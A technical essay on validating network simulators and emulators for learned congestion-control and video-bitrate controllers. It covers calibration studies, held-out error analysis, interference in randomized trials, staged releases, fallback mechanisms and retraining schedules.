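Calibration means adjusting a simulator's parameters until its results match measurements. An influential example comes from Pantheon, a Stanford platform that ran more than a dozen congestion controllers over real Internet paths. In *Practical Machine Learning for Sequential Decision Problems on the Internet*, Yan (2020) proposes judging an emulator by whether it can replace the real path without changing how the controllers perform. By this standard, more detail is useful only if it improves the match. Yan warns that extra parameters can make the match misleading by letting the emulator fit peculiarities of the data.

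Pantheon's emulators have only five parameters: the speed of the slowest link, a fixed delay, the queue size, a random loss rate, and whether packets are delivered at even or irregular intervals. An automated search tries a set of values, runs all the controllers over the emulated link, and calculates the average percentage error in their mean throughput and 95th-percentile delay. It then uses the results so far to choose the next values. Fitting one path took about two hours on 30 rented machines.

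The emulators' average error ranged from 13% to 25% across six paths, with a mean of 17%. They also roughly preserved the controllers' ranking. For a wired path to China, Yan added the parameters one at a time. The error was 212% with only the link speed, 190% after adding the delay, 32% after adding the queue size, and 18% after adding random loss. On a mobile path in Colombia, adding irregular deliveries cut the error from 24% to 13%.

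These errors were measured on the controllers used to fit the emulators. Yan also left out one controller at a time and reports that the emulators predicted its performance to within about 20%, but doesn't give the individual results. The small increase from 17% suggests that the emulators weren't just overfitted to the known controllers. It is weak evidence of how accurate they would be for an RL controller that behaves unlike any of those.

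Even so, the emulators were good enough to train Indigo, a learned congestion controller that Yan and colleagues report performed well on the real Internet. For each emulated link, they searched for the best fixed congestion window, then trained a neural network to choose actions that moved the window towards it. The result is evidence about the emulators and the training method together, because imitating a known good answer gives a policy less opportunity to exploit an emulator's errors than RL does.

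### iBox and unseen controllers

iBox, which builds a simulator of a path from packet recordings, went through a stricter test. Its developers fitted it using only Cubic and then predicted the results of controllers it had never seen. They estimated the link speed from the highest rate at which packets arrived, the fixed delay from moments when the queue was empty, and the queue size from moments when it was full. They then added competing traffic in two ways. The simpler version replays an estimated rate. The reactive version searches for up to three imaginary Cubic senders, with start and end times, that would explain the recording.

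For BBR on a mobile path in China, the errors were:

| | No competing traffic | Replayed traffic | Reactive traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of the 95th-percentile delays | 44% | 14% | 6% |
| Mean throughput | 36% | 22% | 9% |
| Median throughput | 2% | 17% | 26% |
| 25th-percentile throughput | 50% | 40% | 9% |

Modelling traffic that reacts to the new sender improved most of the results but increased the error in median throughput from 2% to 26%. A developer who checked only the median would have chosen the version without competing traffic, even though that version was off by half for the slower connections.

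iBox's developers also compared it with Pantheon's emulator on one wired path in Nepal, using Vegas as the test controller. iBox's throughput was off by 1% and Pantheon's by 19%. The largest difference was in packet loss, which was 3.5% on the real path, 3.6% in iBox and 6.3% in Pantheon's emulator. The original code for calibrating Pantheon's emulators wasn't available, so the comparison covers only a path with published settings.

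### CellTwin and the base station's reactions

Simulators of mobile networks are harder to calibrate because the capacity a sender gets depends partly on how it sends. Every half millisecond, a 5G base station divides its radio capacity among the connected phones according to their signal quality, how much data is waiting for each one, and rules that the vendor keeps secret. *CellTwin* (Wan, Xie and Jamieson, 2026) demonstrates the problem using Copa, a congestion controller that keeps queues short. On a live T-Mobile network, a sender that always filled the queue got 270 Mbit/s, while Copa got 15 Mbit/s. An emulator that replayed capacity recorded with a full queue gave Copa about four times its real throughput.

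CellTwin is an emulator whose neural networks imitate the base station's decisions. Wan and colleagues trained them on 237 two-minute sessions, recorded over three months with up to four of their own phones. They listened to the base station's radio signals to learn how much capacity each phone received, and used precisely synchronised clocks to estimate how much data was waiting. Another neural network inferred the traffic of other people's phones. During a test, CellTwin replays the signal quality but calculates the capacity from the queue that the new sender creates.

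Wan and colleagues measured error as the earth mover's distance divided by the live average. The error in the chosen video bitrate was below 5% for three bitrate controllers and 5.9% for a fourth. The error in the amount of video in the player's buffer was 15% to 48%. The buffer determines when playback stalls, so the buffer error matters more to a developer who cares about stalls. For video calls, the error in target bitrate was 23%, compared with more than 55% for both competing emulators. When two congestion controllers shared the base station, most errors were around 20%.

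The training data included none of the four bitrate controllers, but it did include the player's default controller, which switches between the same rules that two of them use, so those two were not entirely new to CellTwin. CellTwin also received the signal quality recorded during the live sessions it had to reproduce, whereas Wan and colleagues recorded the competitors' traces immediately afterwards. This difference may have given CellTwin a small advantage. Because CellTwin received recorded signal quality, the tests also don't measure how well it predicts performance under future radio conditions.

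### Why a good fit does not validate a new controller

Different mechanisms can explain the same measurements. Suppose all the known controllers keep a queue nearly full, and bursts of competing traffic make it overflow, so they lose 2% of their packets. An emulator that drops 2% of packets at random reproduces this loss rate. A new controller that keeps the queue short would lose almost nothing on the real path, but the emulator would still drop 2% of its packets. Training in the emulator would then not reward the new controller for avoiding losses.

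The Nepal comparison fits this pattern. Vegas, which slows down when delay rises, lost far too many packets in Pantheon's emulator. The iBox paper attributes its better result partly to Pantheon's use of random loss in place of competing traffic. Pantheon's calibration search also aimed to match only throughput and delay, so it did not directly penalize a wrong loss rate.

A new controller also bases its decisions on the simulator's output. Anshumaan and colleagues list this as one of the main challenges in simulating a path. If the simulator predicts too little delay, the controller sends faster, which changes the next delay the simulator has to predict. A test that feeds the simulator a recorded sequence of packets can miss errors that grow this way.

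Yan describes each additional controller as a new probe that might push the network into an unusual state and expose a mismatch with the simulator. Testing with three cautious controllers therefore gives weaker evidence of the simulator's accuracy than testing with three that behave very differently. An RL policy needs a wider margin than a held-out hand-written controller, because training selected it for scoring well in simulation.

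### Is a predicted 30% reduction in stalls convincing?

Suppose a video service's current controller stalls for 0.20% of viewing time, and a simulator predicts 0.14% for a new one, which is 30% less. The service has measured the current controller, so only the prediction for the new one is uncertain. If earlier held-out errors are a fair guide, the real change could be:

| Error in the prediction | If the prediction is too low | If the prediction is too high |
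|---|---|---|
| 2% | 29% less stalling | 31% less stalling |
| 28% | 3% less | 45% less |
| 49% | 37% more | 53% less |
| 68% | 119% more | 58% less |

With errors of up to 28%, the new controller is still better, though perhaps only slightly. With errors of 49% to 68%, the developer can't tell whether it would be better or worse. In this comparison, a predicted reduction disappears once the prediction is too low by a larger percentage than the reduction. The new controller's error could also be larger than any of the held-out errors, which come from only a few controllers.

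The developer could instead simulate both controllers on the same conditions. If $s$ is a real stall ratio, $\hat s$ the simulated one and $e$ the relative error, then

$$\frac{\hat s_{\text{new}}}{\hat s_{\text{old}}} = \frac{s_{\text{new}}}{s_{\text{old}}} \times \frac{1 + e_{\text{new}}}{1 + e_{\text{old}}} .$$

If the simulator overestimates both stall ratios by 60%, it predicts 0.32% instead of 0.2% and 0.224% instead of 0.14%, but it still predicts the 30% reduction correctly. Shared errors like this are likely when their cause doesn't depend on the controller's choices, for example when the traces come from an unusually congested month.

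Errors that depend on the controller's choices may not cancel when two controllers are compared, and can even add up. If the simulator overestimates the current controller's stalls by 20% and underestimates the new one's by 20%, a predicted 30% reduction in stalls is really a 5% increase. Replaying throughput can cause such errors when the two controllers choose different chunk sizes.

In its live test on Puffer, CausalSim predicted that a retuned controller would stall 37% less than its established competitor, and it stalled 30% less. The developers considered it meaningless to compare the predicted stall ratios with the live ones, because Puffer's audience or its networks had changed since they collected their data, but the comparison between controllers was still useful. Ordinary replay had ranked the two controllers the wrong way round, so its errors can't have cancelled in the comparison.

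A developer should therefore measure how accurately the simulator compares controllers. This means holding out at least one controller from every pair with live results, predicting the ratio of the pair's stall times and checking it against the measured ratio. If the predicted ratios were never off by more than 10%, a predicted 30% reduction in stall time would justify a live trial, even if the predicted stall ratios for individual controllers were off by 60%. Live measurements also have a margin of error, which in Puffer's main trial was 13% to 21% of each controller's stall ratio, so an apparent simulator error of that size could be chance.

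### What should a validation record contain?

Standards bodies have begun to define network digital twins, which are network models that operators keep up to date with data from the real network. ITU-T's *Digital twin network* (2023), from the United Nations agency for telecommunications, defines levels of capability and indicators for data, modelling, trustworthiness and other aspects. ITU-T's *Digital twin networks* (2026) sets requirements for the models and their interfaces. ISO/IEC's *Digital twin* gives a maturity model for any industry and uses a power plant as its example. Zhou, Yang and colleagues' *Network Digital Twin (NDT)* (2026), written for an Internet research group, sets out a reference architecture and lists high-fidelity modelling as an open challenge. It is explicitly not a candidate for an Internet standard.

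None of these documents appears to set a numerical limit on prediction error. A universal limit would be hard to justify because the acceptable error depends on the size of the predicted gain. A 10% error would not erase a predicted gain of 30%, but it is far larger than the 0.4% reduction in stalls that Facebook measured for its RL controller.

Developers can set their own limits and write them down before they see the new controller's score. The record below combines the practices described above. It is not an established standard, and its figures are invented.

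| Entry | What to record | Example for a bitrate controller |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | The decision, and the smallest difference that matters | Choose one of three candidates for a live trial; a 10% change in stalls matters |
| Omissions | What the simulator leaves out or holds fixed, and the likely effect | No server queues; servers are 30% busy, so the effect should be small |
| Tested range | Conditions and actions covered by real data | Home connections of 1 to 50 Mbit/s; no satellite links; chunks up to 2 megabytes |
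| Held-out errors | Error for each held-out controller and each pair, with how much their actions differed | Stall ratios off by 5%, 12% and 22%; comparisons off by up to 10% |
| Tail errors | Errors for the worst sessions and for important groups | Stalls on the slowest 5% of connections underestimated by 35% |
| Expiry conditions | Changes that require new tests | New TCP version, new chunk length, or six months |

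With this record, developers could choose a candidate for the trial based on a predicted 30% reduction in overall stalls. They could not rely on the same prediction for the slowest connections, because the simulator's error there is larger than the gain. A policy that often requests three-megabyte chunks would fall outside the tested range, regardless of its simulated score.

How long a simulator stays accurate depends on how quickly the network changes. When Yan and colleagues measured a mobile path from Brazil to Colombia twice, two days apart, most controllers had lower throughput and longer delays the second time. Vegas's throughput had fallen by 23%, but its delay had also fallen, by more than half. An emulator fitted on the first day would have been wrong two days later. iBox's developers say their model needs new data if the mix of competing traffic changes, for instance if BBR replaces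 Cubic as the dominant protocol. CellTwin needs retraining for a different operator or when the base station's scheduling rules change, which takes new recordings and about a week on four graphics processors.

An operator may not hear about such changes, so developers can simulate the current controller on fresh data every week and compare the result with its live performance. If the error grows beyond the recorded range, the record is out of date. Even if the error stays within that range, the simulator may have become inaccurate for the new controller, because the weekly check covers only the conditions that the current controller creates.

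## What can only be learned on live traffic, and how is it tested safely?

Developers can learn how the real network responds to a new controller only by letting it control live traffic. Operators limit the risk by releasing the controller in stages, and each stage can reveal things the simulator left out that the previous stage can't.

| Stage | What it can reveal | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
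| The service records the new controller's choices without carrying them out | Missing inputs, slow computation, conditions unlike the training data | How the network responds to those choices |
| A few percent of traffic, for hours or days | Crashes, failed requests, large losses of quality | Small differences and rare failures |
| A randomized trial, for weeks or months | Errors in simulated delay, loss or download time that change average results | Effects that need most of the traffic to use the controller |
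| Wider use | Changes in cache contents, server load and shared links | Conditions that haven't occurred yet |

### Recording choices without acting on them

Before a new controller affects any users, developers can run it in shadow mode. It receives the same live observations as the current controller and computes its own choices, but the service carries out only the current controller's. Developers can then check whether any inputs are missing in production, whether the new controller computes fast enough on real machines, how often live conditions fall outside the range it trained on, and how often the two controllers disagree.

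When the new and current controllers disagree, shadow mode can't show what the new controller's choice would have led to, because only the current controller's choices are carried out. An error like the missing buffer limit in the earlier queue example would therefore stay hidden.

Developers of request-handling systems can also copy live requests to a second system, which processes them but discards its responses. Google's *Canarying Releases*, a guide for engineers who run large services, calls this traffic teeing and warns that it can mislead when systems keep state. If the two systems share a cache, the original request may load a file just before its copy needs it, making the second system look faster than it is.

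### A small share of traffic

In Google's terminology, a "canary" is the part of a service that receives a change first. If a faulty new version fails 20% of its requests but handles only 5% of the traffic, it causes 1% of all requests to fail. Giving it a small share of traffic protects users, but also makes the fault easy to miss on a graph of the whole service, so engineers need to measure the canary and the rest separately.

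The guide recommends starting with a very small canary and looking only for the clearest signs of trouble, such as crashes and failed requests. Engineers can then increase its share of the traffic and look at measures that need more data. Performance faults usually appear only under heavy load, so a controller that did well at four in the morning may fail in the evening. The measurements also have to fit the length of the test. If engineers judge a 30-minute canary by errors per hour, they may blame it for errors that happened before it started.

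A canary often shares databases and networks with the rest of the service. If a bad canary slows these down, the canary and the rest of the service both get worse, so comparing them doesn't reveal the problem. Google therefore recommends also checking absolute limits, such as the highest acceptable error rate.

### How much data does a trial need?

Yan and colleagues estimate that it takes about two stream-years of data to reliably distinguish two bitrate controllers whose true performance differs by 15%. A stream-year is one year of video playback, added up over all viewers. Puffer had about 60 streams running at any time, so it collected two stream-years in 12 days.

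That estimate seems optimistic for stalls, which happened in only 4% of streams in Puffer's main trial. Each controller had at least 2.5 stream-years of data, but the margin of error on its stall ratio was at best 13%. The margin for comparing two controllers with 13% margins is $\sqrt{13^2 + 13^2}$, or about 18%, so the trial could easily have missed a 15% difference in stalls.

Detecting smaller differences takes far more data, because the amount required grows with the inverse square of the difference. If detecting a 15% difference takes two stream-years, detecting a 1% difference takes 225 times as much, or 450 stream-years. Puffer would need seven and a half years to collect that. YouTube, which Yan and colleagues understood to average more than 60 million simultaneous streams, could collect it in about four minutes using all its traffic.

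Measuring rare failures takes a lot of traffic. Suppose a new controller doubles the share of sessions that fail from 10% to 20%. A standard test with about 200 sessions per controller has an 80% chance of detecting this. If the share doubles from 0.01% to 0.02%, the test needs about 235,000 sessions per controller for the same chance. Both tests compare roughly 20 failures with 40, but the rare failures take over a thousand times as long to accumulate.

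A trial with no failures is also weaker evidence than it seems. After 30,000 sessions without a failure, a developer can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about 1 in 10,000, and that assumes the sessions are independent. If failures come in clusters, for instance because a storm damages one region's network, thousands of sessions on calm days reveal little about how the controller handles a storm.

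### When both groups share a link

Groups that share a link can affect each other despite random assignment, and *Unbiased Experiments in Congested Networks*, by Spang, Hannan and colleagues, shows that this can badly distort a trial. In one laboratory test, ten applications shared a 10 Gbit/s link, and each used either one or two TCP connections. If every connection gets an equal share and only one application opens two, that application gets 1.82 Gbit/s and the others get 0.91 each. If all ten open two, each gets 1 Gbit/s, the same as if they had all used one.

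The measurements followed this pattern. In every mixture, applications with two connections had twice the throughput of the others, with no difference in how much data they had to resend. When all ten applications used two connections, throughput didn't improve, and the share of resent data tripled. A developer who relied on a small trial would have released a change that helped nobody and made the link more congested.

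The mistake comes from measuring the wrong difference. Let $\mu_T(p)$ be the average result for sessions with the new controller when a share $p$ of all sessions uses it, and let $\mu_C(p)$ be the average for the remaining sessions. A randomized trial measures

$$\mu_T(p) - \mu_C(p),$$

but an operator deciding on a full release needs to know

$$\mu_T(1) - \mu_C(0).$$

The difference between the two groups in an A/B test equals the effect of applying the change to all traffic if the groups don't affect each other. Interference between them can make a good change look bad. In one test, connections that paced their packets had half the throughput of those that didn't, whatever share of connections paced. But when all of them paced, throughput was the same as when none did, and they resent much less data. In tests of the congestion controllers BBR and Cubic, whichever one only a few connections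 used looked much faster, although throughput was the same whether all connections used BBR or all used Cubic.

### The Netflix experiment

Spang and colleagues then tested interference on real viewers. During the COVID-19 pandemic, Netflix had limited its video bitrates to reduce congestion, and before-and-after measurements suggested that this worked. But when the researchers limited only some of the sessions on a congested network, the limited sessions seemed to get slightly worse throughput and delay.

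An experiment at Netflix used two 100 Gbit/s links to one Internet provider, with similar traffic and regular evening congestion. It limited the bitrate of 95% of sessions on the first link and 5% on the second, over five days and about 14 million sessions. Within each link, the limited sessions had about 5% lower throughput than the rest. But the limited sessions on the first link had 12% higher throughput than the unlimited sessions on the second. The unlimited sessions on the first link had 16% higher throughput than those on the second, because they competed with less traffic.

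Both ordinary comparisons therefore got the direction wrong. They estimated the fall in video bitrate fairly well, since the limit acts directly on each session regardless of the other sessions. The two links weren't identical. In the week before the experiment, 20% more sessions on the first link had stalls, but throughput and delay didn't differ detectably.

This design is rarely possible. Netflix has thousands of such links, and only these two were suitable. Spang and colleagues propose two alternatives that other operators could use:

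- **Measuring during a gradual release.** Engineers usually raise a new controller's share of traffic in steps anyway, so they can compare results at each step with those before the release. The weakness is that traffic also changes for other reasons, such as weekends and holidays. Engineers may also stop too early. A change like pacing would look harmful at 5% and only slightly better at 10%.
- **Switchback experiments.** On one network, the operator chooses at random, day by day, whether nearly all traffic uses the new controller or the old one. Random choice makes it less likely that another event lines up with the new controller's days. But sessions that run past a switch can affect the next period, and each day counts as roughly one observation, so a short experiment has wide margins of error.

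The researchers simulated both designs by taking some days from one Netflix link and some from the other. The paired-link estimate fell within the switchback's margin of error for every measure. The gradual release also came close for most measures, but its throughput estimate was biased, probably because its "after" period included the weekend. This test was easier than a real switchback because each link kept the same setting throughout, so no effects could carry over from one day to the next.

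Trial groups can interfere with each other through shared servers as well as shared links. If a bitrate controller makes servers do 10% more work per session, a trial on 5% of sessions raises total load by only 0.5%, and both groups wait in the same slightly longer queues. A full release raises load by the full 10%, which could be enough to start a retry-driven overload that no small trial would have produced.

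### Returning to a simple controller

Staged release reduces the number of users a bad controller can harm, but conditions can still change after it passes every stage. Rotman, Schapira and Tamar (2020), in *Online Safety Assurance for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, proposed detecting when a learned controller is in unfamiliar conditions and handing control to a simple one. They used Pensieve, with buffer-based control as the fallback, and tried three warning signals:

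- **Unfamiliar observations.** A statistical model learns what recent throughput looked like in training, using its average and variability. The player switches to the fallback after three unfamiliar readings in a row.
- **Disagreement between policies.** The developer trains five copies of Pensieve that differ only in their random starting parameters. If the copies prefer different bitrates, the training data probably didn't settle what to do.
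- **Disagreement between value estimates.** Five neural networks predict the future reward of the same policy. If their predictions diverge, nobody can be sure how well the policy will do from here.

For both kinds of disagreement, the system discards the two outputs furthest from the average and switches only if the disagreement among the other three fluctuates too much for long enough. Each check takes 0.5 to 4 milliseconds, which is negligible for a decision made every few seconds.

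Rotman and colleagues tested the signals in an emulator with six sets of bandwidth traces, two recorded on mobile networks and four synthetic. Plain Pensieve always beat buffer-based control when its training and test traces came from the same set, but usually lost when they came from different sets. In some of those cases it did worse than picking bitrates at random.

All three signals improved the average, median and worst results over the 30 mismatched pairs. Detecting unfamiliar observations gave the best average and worst-case results, while disagreement between value estimates gave the best single result. Disagreement between policies still did worse on average than random choice. The researchers suspect that the five copies had learned different but equally good policies, so they disagreed even in familiar conditions and the threshold had to be set too high to detect real problems.

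In familiar conditions, all three versions scored below plain Pensieve but above buffer-based control, because false alarms sometimes switched control from Pensieve to the weaker buffer-based controller. Whether the detector is worth using depends on how often conditions are unfamiliar. Suppose the learned controller scores 100 in familiar conditions and 40 in unfamiliar ones, while the simple controller scores 90 and 80. If the detector switches to the simple controller 20% of the time in familiar conditions and 70% of the time in unfamiliar ones, it lowers the score by 2 points in familiar conditions and raises it by 28 in unfamiliar ones. The detector then improves the average score only if conditions are unfamiliar more than about 7% of the time.

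A fallback can also come too late. *Mowgli* trained an RL controller for video calls by trial and error in a test network, where a mechanism switched back to the existing controller when it detected that the sender was overloading the path. The switch came only after the damage had begun, and during training 62% of calls still had a lower bitrate than under the existing controller and 43% had more freezes.

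Some simulator errors trigger no warning. The detector that monitors throughput can't pick up unusual packet reordering. More generally, if the simulator predicts the wrong response to an action in conditions that look ordinary, every observation will resemble the training data, and all five policies may choose the same wrong action with high confidence.

### Correcting specific weaknesses

An operator can also keep the learned controller in charge and correct it only in situations where it is known to make mistakes. *Worst-Case Discovery and Runtime Protection for RL-Based Network Controllers* describes a system called ReGuard that does this. ReGuard searches for conditions in which the controller performs badly, then compares the controller's decisions there with those of a better method to see whether they were too aggressive or too cautious. From many such comparisons it derives short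 rules based on what the controller observes, such as a low buffer combined with slow downloads. In service, ReGuard adjusts the controller's choice only when a rule matches.

In one workload, Park's load balancer sent 97% of small jobs to slow servers while fast ones sat idle. ReGuard's rules detect this pattern and make the fast servers available again. The first set of rules removed 79% to 85% of the performance gap in the worst conditions found for Pensieve, Park's balancer and Sage, an RL congestion controller. The rules also slightly improved performance in normal conditions, while retraining on difficult cases often reduced it.

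These results come from simulators for video and load balancing and from an emulator for congestion control, so ReGuard can't learn a rule about a mechanism that the simulator or emulator leaves out.

### Learning from the current controller's logs

*Mowgli* avoids both simulation and live trial and error by learning from the logs of GCC, the existing controller for video calls. GCC often makes the right change too late. In one example, it took three seconds to lower its rate enough after bandwidth dropped, and in another it took 40 seconds to catch up after bandwidth rose. A learner can therefore find good actions in the logs and work out which observations should have triggered them sooner.

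To estimate how much this could help, Mowgli evaluated an imaginary controller that had full knowledge of the bandwidth but could use only rates that GCC had chosen at some point in the same call. This controller raised average bitrate by 19% and reduced freezes by 80%.

A learner without that knowledge has to guess what would have happened if GCC had acted sooner. Mowgli trains a neural network to predict the total future reward $Q(s, a)$ of choosing rate $a$ in state $s$, and a policy that picks the rate with the highest prediction. The danger is that the policy will seek out rates whose value the network overestimates because the logs contain no similar choice. Mowgli therefore adds a penalty to the network's training error,

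$$\lambda\left(\mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi}[Q(s,a)] - \mathbb{E}_{a \sim D}[Q(s,a)]\right),$$

where $\pi$ is the new policy, $D$ is the log and $\lambda$ sets the penalty's weight. Training lowers the predictions for rates the policy favours and raises them for rates GCC actually chose. A new rate has to look clearly better before the policy will prefer it. Mowgli also predicts a range of possible rewards instead of an average, because the same choice can turn out differently when the network changes. Removing either technique raised the 90th-percentile freeze rate more than tenfold.

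Mowgli's developers had no access to a real calling service, so they produced the logs by running GCC over emulated links. On new traces from the same collection of home broadband and 3G recordings, Mowgli's bitrate was 15% to 39% higher than GCC's and its freeze rate was 60% to 100% lower, depending on the percentile. At the 90th percentile, calls were frozen 2.9% of the time with Mowgli and 7.1% with GCC.

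They also trained a version on more than eight hours of GCC calls over real 4G networks in two American cities. It achieved higher bitrates than GCC there and in two other cities, where the gain ranged from 2% to 21%. With only 120 calls per controller in each pair of cities, they couldn't tell whether freezes had changed. The live test supports the claim about bitrate but not the large reduction in freezes seen under emulation.

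Logs from one controller have gaps that more logging won't fill. GCC's logs contain no data on what happens at rates GCC never tried, or on how other traffic would react to a more aggressive sender.

The logs also don't cover networks that GCC's users didn't have. When the developers trained Mowgli on 4G and 5G logs and tested it on home broadband and 3G, its median bitrate was 46% lower than that of a version trained on logs from those networks, and its 75th-percentile freeze rate was about 40 times higher. A version trained on both sets of logs did almost as well as the one trained only on home broadband and 3G.

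### Do controllers become outdated?

Yan and colleagues found no measurable benefit from retraining Fugu every day to keep up with changing networks, and called the practice "overkill". Fugu is a video controller that learned from Puffer's own sessions. Each daily retraining used the previous two weeks of data and took about six hours on a 48-core server. In late 2019, they compared the retrainedController with four versions that had stopped learning between February and May, using 10.7 stream-years of video.

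This doesn't show that controllers never become outdated. The data was split among five versions, leaving about two stream-years for each, so the comparison could easily have missed a 10% difference in stalls. The oldest version was less than a year old, and every version served the same site from the same server. Yan and colleagues suggest that Puffer's audience may not have changed much, and say they can't rule out a sudden failure when someone connects from an unfamiliar kind of network. Mowgli's result on the wrong networks shows how severe such a failure can be for a learned controller.

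*On Sample Selection for Continual Learning* (Dietmüller, Jacob and Vanbever, 2024) followed the comparison for almost 900 days. On average, daily retraining improved picture quality by 0.17% and reduced stalls by about 4%, but the results varied widely. In some months the retrained version stalled half as much as the version that never changed, and in others twice as much.

They attribute this to how the training data was chosen. Fugu was retrained on random samples, which included few difficult sessions because most sessions are alike. Whether the samples included useful rare cases varied by chance from day to day. Doubling the number of random samples had almost no effect.

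Their system, Memento, keeps the samples that have few others like them. It combines old and new samples, groups them into batches, and measures how similar the batches are. It then discards samples, mostly from batches that resemble many others, until the rest fit in memory. It retrains only if the remaining samples cover noticeably more conditions than before. Over nine months on Puffer, Memento retrained seven times. Its video stalled 14% less than with a version that was never retrained, and picture quality was 0.13% lower. A difference of that size takes years of video to measure, so the exact figure is uncertain.

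Keeping old samples helps when new kinds of connection appear or familiar ones become rare, but it can hurt when the network itself changes. If an operator replaces the congestion controller, for example, the same chunk on the same connection may take more or less time to download, which would make the old samples wrong. Dietmüller and colleagues say such changes are hard to detect, and that discarding samples by mistake could lose rare cases that took months to collect.

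Each retrained policy is also a new release. According to Google, changes to programs and settings trigger most of its incidents, and a service that releases every day can't spend a week testing each version. A controller that retrains daily therefore collects at most a day of live data on each policy before replacing it, while Memento's schedule would allow five or six weeks.
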